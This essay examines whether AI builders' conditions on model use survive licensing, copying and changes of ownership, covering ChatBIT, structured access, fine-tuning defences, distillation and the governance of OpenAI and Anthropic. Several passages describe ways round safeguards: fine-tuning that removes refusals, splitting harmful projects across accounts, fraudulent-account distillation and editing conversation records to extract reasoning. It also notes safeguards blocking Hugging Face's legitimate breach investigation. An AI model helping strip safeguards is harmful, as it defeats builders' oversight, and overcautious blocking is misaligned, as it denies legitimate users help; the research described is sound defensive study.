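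Use restrictions seem to be lost most often when developers build a model into a piece of software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that AI licences with use restrictions survived this step in only 0.4 per cent of cases, compared with 25.3 per cent for copyleft licences, which require people to share derived software on the same terms. The 0.4 per cent figure probably makes violations look more common than they are, because a program that fetches a model from elsewhere is not necessarily distributing it, and its author can usually choose any licence for the program's own code. But someone who reads only that licence will not find out about the restrictions on the model.

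Restrictions are sometimes left out of a model's documentation by accident. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes Kurdish speech models that researchers had fine-tuned from F5-TTS. The F5-TTS code is licensed for any use, but its weights are licensed only for non-commercial use. The Kurdish models inherited that limit, along with a ban on derived works that applied to the audiobooks used in training. Their documentation mentioned neither restriction, so a company in C's position could have read all of it and still broken the terms.

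Builders will seldom find out when someone breaks a licence's terms. McDuff and colleagues, who support restrictive licences, say that tools for tracking whether people obey them are "severely lacking". A scanner can find code under a particular licence, but it can't easily detect how someone is using that code.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known breach of an AI licence became public because the people responsible published a paper about it. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model for answering military questions and processing intelligence. The researchers, from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Reuters reported on the paper that November. The researchers did not say whether the army had used the model.

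Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It added that one outdated American model mattered little when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, making an exception to the policy's ban on military use.

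Meta had few other options. It isn't publicly known whether the researchers accepted Meta's terms or got a copy elsewhere. When the first version of Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but it gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices, according to Henderson and Lemley. Even with a perfect legal claim, Meta would have had to sue a Chinese military academy, probably in China. Meta couldn't switch the model off, and a court order could not have removed the knowledge the researchers had gained from it.

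The ChatBIT case supports what PGP suggested about foreign armies, but it is weak evidence about companies, because courts can seize their assets. *Beyond the Binary* concludes that access to the weights matters more than the legal terms, because licences are so hard to enforce.

### Why nobody has tested the terms in court

By early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no builder that had gone to court to enforce a licence's ban on harmful uses. As of December 2026, no court seems to have enforced such a ban against a user of an open-weight model. Builders have had opportunities to sue. For example, Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to harass people, but people have widely used it to make fake sexual images of real women.

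Public officials have been more active. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The suit relied on a California consumer protection law, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a licence.

Microsoft has come closer than most builders to enforcing its terms against strangers, but its case involved a hosted service. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service and produce harmful images. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's claims were largely about breaking into its systems, which someone who runs downloaded weights at home doesn't need to do.

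Builders have reasons besides cost not to sue. Many of them trained their models on text and pictures from websites whose terms forbade it. Henderson and Lemley point out that a builder who persuades a court to enforce its own terms may help those websites enforce theirs. A builder who loses may set a precedent that frees other builders' users too, whereas an untested licence leaves users unsure whether it binds them.

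The main reply to Henderson and Lemley relies on that uncertainty. Contractor and colleagues had argued that large organisations review the licences of the software they use and will mostly obey them to avoid expensive lawsuits. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, and cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when a court wouldn't enforce them. In the earlier cases, Netscape and the seed companies likewise obeyed restrictions that individuals ignored.

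But Henderson and Lemley think this kind of obedience has drawbacks. Llama 3.2's ban on getting round safety measures has no exception for researchers who want to test them, so it may discourage honest researchers without stopping criminals. Obedience to licence terms may also make lawmakers too confident in them. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to make their licensees keep a hidden label in AI-generated content, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the label, but revocation has little effect if the licensee never needed a licence.

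They would rather have legislatures ban the harmful uses directly, which would reach C as well as B. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, consider going further by voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that use many unenforceable ones. Chae and colleagues accept that copyright is unlikely to cover weights but still want better licences, written for open-weight models and combined with standard use policies. Better drafting would help with people who download directly from the builder and with companies that want to follow the rules, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

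How much a first judgment would settle depends on what the court had to decide. If a builder sued a company that had clicked to accept the licence, a win would show that bans on harmful uses can be enforceable as contract terms, but not whether they bind people who never accepted the licence. A ruling on whether copyright protects weights would matter far more. If it does, builders could act against people like B and have republished copies taken down, though they would still have to overcome *MDY* to have a forbidden use treated as infringement. Without copyright protection, once someone passed the model on without the ban on use, the ban would not bind later recipients.

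## Whether safeguards last once the model can be copied

Unlike licence terms, safeguards built into a model still work when someone downloads it third-hand without the licence. But anyone with a copy can retrain the model, which may remove the safeguards. A builder can either keep the model on its own computers or publish the weights and try to make the safeguards hard to remove.

### Structured access

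Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued for hosting a model instead of publishing its weights. The weights are information that people can copy and share, and also a tool that they can use to write an essay or sort social media posts. Publishing the weights gives away both, while hosting lets people use the tool without getting the information they would need to rebuild or alter it.

Shevlane doubts that a builder can get the same result by publishing part of the information, because users of a dual-use technology either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about its offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online got the whole chatbot, and everyone else could not use it.

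Under structured access, the builder sets rules about who may use the model and for what, and stops users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own. A builder that doesn't want its model diagnosing patients could remove medicine from the training data. Or it could host the model and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis, which leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes. OpenAI allowed some uses of its language model GPT-3, such as picking out keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

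Shevlane accepts that this arrangement concentrates power in AI companies, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could take over decisions about access. He also doubts that publishing weights would spread power more evenly. People who download a model are free to use it but gain no say in how others use it, and those who benefit most may already be powerful. An employee, for example, can't simply start using a surveillance system to monitor the boss. This is a fair answer to people who equate publication with democracy, but a weaker answer to Abiri's objection to a company making the rules, because the leading companies still mostly decide for themselves who gets access.

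### Staged release, then and now

In an early attempt at caution, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use it to write fake news. It published the smallest of several versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for misuse in between. Shevlane doesn't count this as structured access. A smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so limiting size is a crude way to withhold one dangerous skill, and OpenAI couldn't take back any version it had published. It didn't fully control the timetable either, since two recent Brown University graduates published their own imitation of the largest version in August.

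In 2026, access to the strongest models depends on who the user is. In April Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

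Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it. Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its best models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

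Anthropic can treat users differently because every request passes through its computers. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026), Anthropic said in June that it sent risky requests to Fable through a separate, more controlled route in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also decided to keep customers' traffic for 30 days, even where it had earlier agreed to keep nothing. Some customers will dislike that, but Anthropic could investigate little without those records.

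Hosting also gives a government a way to cut off every user at once. SuanNi's *From Claude Fable 5 Shutdown to GLM‑5.2 Full Release* reports that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within three days of launch, at the US government's demand. The interruption was temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the next version of Fable was on general sale, while Anthropic still offered the matching version of Mythos only to vetted partners.

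Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models in 2026, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Publishing after a delay

Z.ai tried to combine vetting with publication. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested the model and gave selected security partners access. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, slightly better than Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, well behind Fable 5's 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5. Z.ai acknowledged that after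 publication it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

The weights of GLM-5.3 are now public, and the model's Hugging Face page records 410,074 downloads in a month. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, had the model study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

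Giving copies only to trusted people doesn't work much better, because any of them can pass the files on. The first Llama leaked about a week after Meta sent it to approved researchers.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals without altering the model.

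### Limits meant to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried for years to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals, mostly by adding defences after the main training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers had consistently undone these defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This is probably because later training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

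O'Brien and colleagues tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Before training, they compiled a list of terms from papers on risky biology and removed documents containing at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main collection. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation that training did. They tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

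The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a different defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

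A filtered model could still answer the dangerous questions, though, if someone gave it a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with that, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. These failures matter less because a person who already has the right passage can read it without a model's help. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this gave no convincing improvement and often made the models better at the test.

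Even the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, since the biology dataset they used and its related tests had cost over $200,000 to make. That might stop an amateur but not a government. Their models were also small and deliberately undertrained. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many, and the experiment doesn't show whether ignorance lasts as well in a model that size.

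Filtering also can't prevent many of the uses that builders forbid. It works on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it did not reliably stop models from producing toxic text, which takes no special knowledge. Scoring civil servants for loyalty and searching intercepted messages don't take special knowledge either. A model only needs to read and summarise well, and a builder can't remove that ability without ruining the product. Hacking is probably an intermediate case. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected with further training, although Axios reports that Z.ai had also trained the model specifically to find flaws.

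Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a model that already has dangerous knowledge, often by simulating attacks during training. O'Brien and colleagues left out one well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found TAR and four other defences weak against attacks much simpler than those their designers had in mind. Adding another defence to TAR made it relatively more robust.

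It is hard to say which method is best because research groups have tended to choose their own attacks and measures. To allow comparison, *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Builders rarely publish such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose builder was known to have reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. The paper adds that an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even on a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps.

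### Copying a hosted model

A company that hosts its model keeps the weights, but a competitor can train its own model on the answers the host gives customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this with over 16 million Claude exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models the same month, according to The Next Web.

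Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign continued. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

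The individual requests often looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, somebody asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which no sensible filter would block. The request becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Someone could also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts and assemble the answers privately. The host can connect the questions only if it keeps records and works out that the accounts belong to the same person, and it won't see what that person asked a competitor's model.

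Anthropic's figures deserve some caution, because it competes with the companies it named and has long supported limits on selling them chips. Distillation is also a normal way for AI companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a long dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models. But Anthropic describes fake accounts in some detail and says it traced some to particular researchers.

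It is less clear how much the companies gained. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, a White House memo said that distillation cannot reproduce the full abilities of American models but lets foreign companies sell similar ones more cheaply and strip out their security features. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any one Chinese company depends on distillation.

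A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a thief could fit its weights on a single disk. The stolen file would not include the host's separate filters on requests and answers. Shevlane therefore treats strong computer security as part of structured access.

### What governments did about distillation

In its memo of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding foreign companies accountable. A day earlier, a House committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give officials 180 days to identify who was extracting American models, and would have them publish the names. The president could freeze the property of those named but would not have to. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about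 the three Chinese companies.

AI companies could also share the signs of fraudulent accounts with each other, but Just Security explains that their lawyers worry about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. It calls on the government to say that narrow sharing of this kind is legal, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-weight companies on its export blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning.

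### How long a lead lasts

Even if a builder guards its model perfectly, it controls the model's capabilities only until someone publishes a similar model. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, was six or seven months behind the leading closed models. Other estimates of the gap range from about three to ten months. AISI compared individual models, while *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, some private.

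| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
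| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far open-weight models lag. Builders can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but can't easily do so for a private one. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking through most of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up, but Epoch's estimate of the general lag grew slightly.

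GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by Epoch's estimate of the lag between open and closed models, it matched closed models from about January or February, before Anthropic's Mythos preview. If the lag stayed the same, an open model would match that preview in October or November 2026. AISI warns against relying on such projections, because the April models made an unusually large jump that open models might not make after the usual lag. Anthropic had already put a version with safeguards on general sale in June, so competition from open models did not end the preview's exclusivity.

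A lead of several months helps defenders, who can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable one. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks open models help defenders too, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted with him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

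How much a lead helps a builder enforce conditions depends on what the customer needs. A customer who always wants the best model depends on the builder for as long as the builder stays ahead, but one with a fixed task needs the builder only until an open model can do that task. The ministry that wants loyalty scores could almost certainly use an open model already, and the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT made do with an early version of Llama. Waiting for an open model can also save money. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

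Builders can't do much to lengthen their lead themselves. They can make distillation harder, and *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that such measures, together with new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Only the government can impose the limits on data centres, so an American builder that relies on its lead to enforce its conditions depends partly on a government that may itself want to break those conditions.

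## Whether founders' conditions survive investors, donors and buyers

A company that hosts its model can close a customer's account, but only if its leaders choose to. Building a leading model costs far more than founders can afford, so they take money from donors, investors or a buyer, who may want different people in charge. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all anticipated this. DeepMind's founders put conditions in the contract when they sold their company, OpenAI's gave control to a non-profit board, and Anthropic's created a special share for an independent trust.

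### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, they asked that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that an ethics board oversee any very advanced AI the laboratory produced.

Few sellers get terms like these, but the terms were in a private contract between Google and people who now worked for Google. Neither company published the agreement or named the members of the ethics board, so outsiders could not tell whether the board ever decided anything.

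DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google to make the company a more independent legal entity, with a structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. By then the founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind had been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, its parent company had recently forgiven £1.1 billion of its debts, and Google owned everything the researchers had made. The founders would have had a better chance before the sale, when Google still needed them to agree to the deal.

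In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit builds Gemini, the family of models that Google sells to businesses and governments. While DeepMind was mainly doing research, a ban on military use of its technology had little effect on Google's business. After the merger, the ban would have covered Google's most important AI product.

### Google's weapons pledge

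Google made a separate promise because its staff protested. In 2017 it had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but it would still work with armed forces on other things, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. That autumn Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications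 it needed, so it's hard to say how much business Google lost because of the pledge.

The pledge was company policy, and no contract, charter or law required Google to keep it. In February 2025 managers replaced the list of forbidden uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing to lead in AI and that democracies should win, which was much the same reason the atomic scientists had given for continuing to work on the bomb.

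Hassabis helped obtain a ban on military use in 2014, but in 2025 he was explaining why Google would drop a weaker one. If he sincerely changed his mind, no funder overrode him. A condition that depends on a founder's wishes can disappear when those wishes change, and outsiders can't easily tell whether he changed his mind independently or because he had worked for the buyer for eleven years.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. The agreement covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo carried in 新浪网's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). Google hasn't published the text, and the exact wording matters, as OpenAI's promise about "intentional" surveillance showed. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI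 on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Gemini also powers GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, which had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). As of December 2026, Google supplies the armed forces on a large scale, and the only publicly known remnants of the 2014 ban on military use are two reported exceptions.

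### OpenAI's non-profit board

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. They said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity and have no shareholders to satisfy. Donations did not come close to covering the cost of computing, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment. The company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first ones, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company.

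Microsoft became OpenAI's main investor, committing about $13 billion by 2023. It got a share of the profits, a licence to OpenAI's technology and, for several years, the exclusive right to supply its computing. But it had no seat on the board, and its licence excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system.

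On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*).

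OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last because the staff could leave together and Microsoft could hire them.

It is less clear what would have happened if the board had been enforcing a condition on how customers used OpenAI's models. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The board gave staff almost no explanation, so staff had little reason to support it. They might have behaved differently if the dispute had been about customers using the models for surveillance, for example.

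### The restructuring of 2025

Investors next tried to change OpenAI's structure by attaching terms to their money. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but it could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of that year.

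OpenAI first proposed that its non-profit give up control in exchange for shares. It couldn't settle this with its investors alone, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have sued to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

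The restructuring took effect that October. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Investors got ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent, and Microsoft received about 27 per cent in the restructuring. Under the October terms, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence. Outside experts would have to confirm any announcement that it had. The founders' board once had the sole power to make that announcement and so end Microsoft's access to newer models.

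OpenAI's non-profit foundation kept more control of the business than investors had wanted. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation appoints and removes every director of the business. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own safety tests. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission.

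Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that these terms are better than the earlier proposals. But most of the foundation's directors also help run the business, and "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

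In ordinary cases the chief executive, or a designee, still decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee's power to stop a release is also poorly suited to enforcing conditions on use. If a customer wanted to use a model for surveillance and the model had passed every test, the committee might have no grounds to object.

### A donor in court

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to try to enforce its founding purpose from outside. He had left the board in 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He argued that he had given money to a charity and that Altman had turned it into a business. OpenAI has said that Musk gave it less than $45 million and that other donors gave more than $90 million.

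A donor usually has a weak legal position because, after an outright gift, American law mostly leaves it to the state attorney general to see that the charity keeps to its purpose. Musk therefore had to show that his gifts came with enforceable promises. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in advance. She called it a toss-up whether the gifts had created a charitable trust, which would have bound OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose.

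In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI's 2025 structure was still in place as of December.

The verdict against Musk doesn't rule out a win by another donor. Jurors may reject a claim because they think nobody made the promise or because the plaintiff sued too late, and neither reason would defeat a donor who had a clear written condition and sued promptly. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the non-profit because he ran a competitor. Still, the attorneys general got OpenAI to change its plans without a trial, while Musk, one of its largest early donors, got nothing after two years in court. A donor who wants a say later should probably put the purpose in writing, along with a right to take the money back.

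### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This commitment is hard to enforce by itself, because Delaware law lets only shareholders, not customers or the wider public, sue directors for failing to balance profit and purpose. In a listed company, holding $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue.

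Anthropic therefore added a trust. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they hold Class T stock, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the number of directors they could elect grew as time passed and the company raised money. They can now elect four of the seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

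For several years nobody outside the company could tell how secure this arrangement was. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large that majority had to be. Some critics worried that Amazon and Google owned too many shares. Others imagined an investor buying enough of the company to remove the trust, installing managers who cared more about profit, and selling once the share price rose.

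In early October 2026, the blogger loops (2026) reviewed Anthropic's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no way for shareholders to override the trustees. The charter required the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. The blogger concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

On 26 October Anthropic applied to list its shares, and the trust agreement became public as one of 33 exhibits, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The filing also set out a new arrangement of votes:

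| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders' own shares | Shares 49.9 per cent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | Has 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
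| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors |

The founders needed Class F because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei had about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new share issues can't dilute Class F, and that the founders keep its votes even if they give away nearly all their other stock. If most of the founders can't agree, Class F votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Class F ends after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

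This mostly removes the danger from investors, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. They could do so by voting, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff beat the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees are not entirely independent voters, because the founders manage the company. They also lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival.

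Google dropped its weapons pledge even though its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have kept a majority of the votes in its parent company. Even so, founders may well be more loyal to a company's purpose than investors are.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through the directors they elect. The trust's powers are therefore narrower than *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) suggests when it reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus requiring managers to leave the release of a dangerous model to the board.

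The trust had also left one of its four seats empty after a director resigned in May. The board then had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive broke ties. The trustees could have filled the seat whenever they liked, which would have given the trust a majority.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust still has its Class T share, which has no expiry date. Once the founders' share has gone, the board will divide into three groups that face election in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Replacing the whole board will then take longer. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but doubts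 that it is the right body to judge AI safety. The current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a global health charity and a Harvard physicist.

There is no public record of the trust overruling Anthropic's managers. The managers themselves decided to refuse the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal did not test whether the trustees could make reluctant managers keep a restriction.

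### A special share under pressure

A hypothetical company shows where this kind of protection is likely to fail. Suppose the company refuses to sell its model for mass surveillance. A trust uses a special share to elect four of its seven directors, and ordinary shareholders elect the other three. Changing the trust's powers requires either the trust's consent or 85 per cent of the ordinary votes. Outside investors own 65 per cent of the ordinary shares, the founders 20 per cent and the staff 15 per cent.

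Investors who dislike the restriction might first propose an amendment to abolish the special share. The founders could veto it, because the investors would win with the founders' support, at exactly 85 per cent, but lose with only the staff's support, at 80 per cent.

If the company then sells new shares to pay for computing and the founders' holding falls to 14 per cent, everyone else together holds 86 per cent. The founders lose their veto, although nobody has voted to change a rule. A fixed percentage therefore protects a company less as it grows. Anthropic's Class F avoids this problem for the founders' general votes, because the founders keep 50.1 per cent however many shares the company sells.

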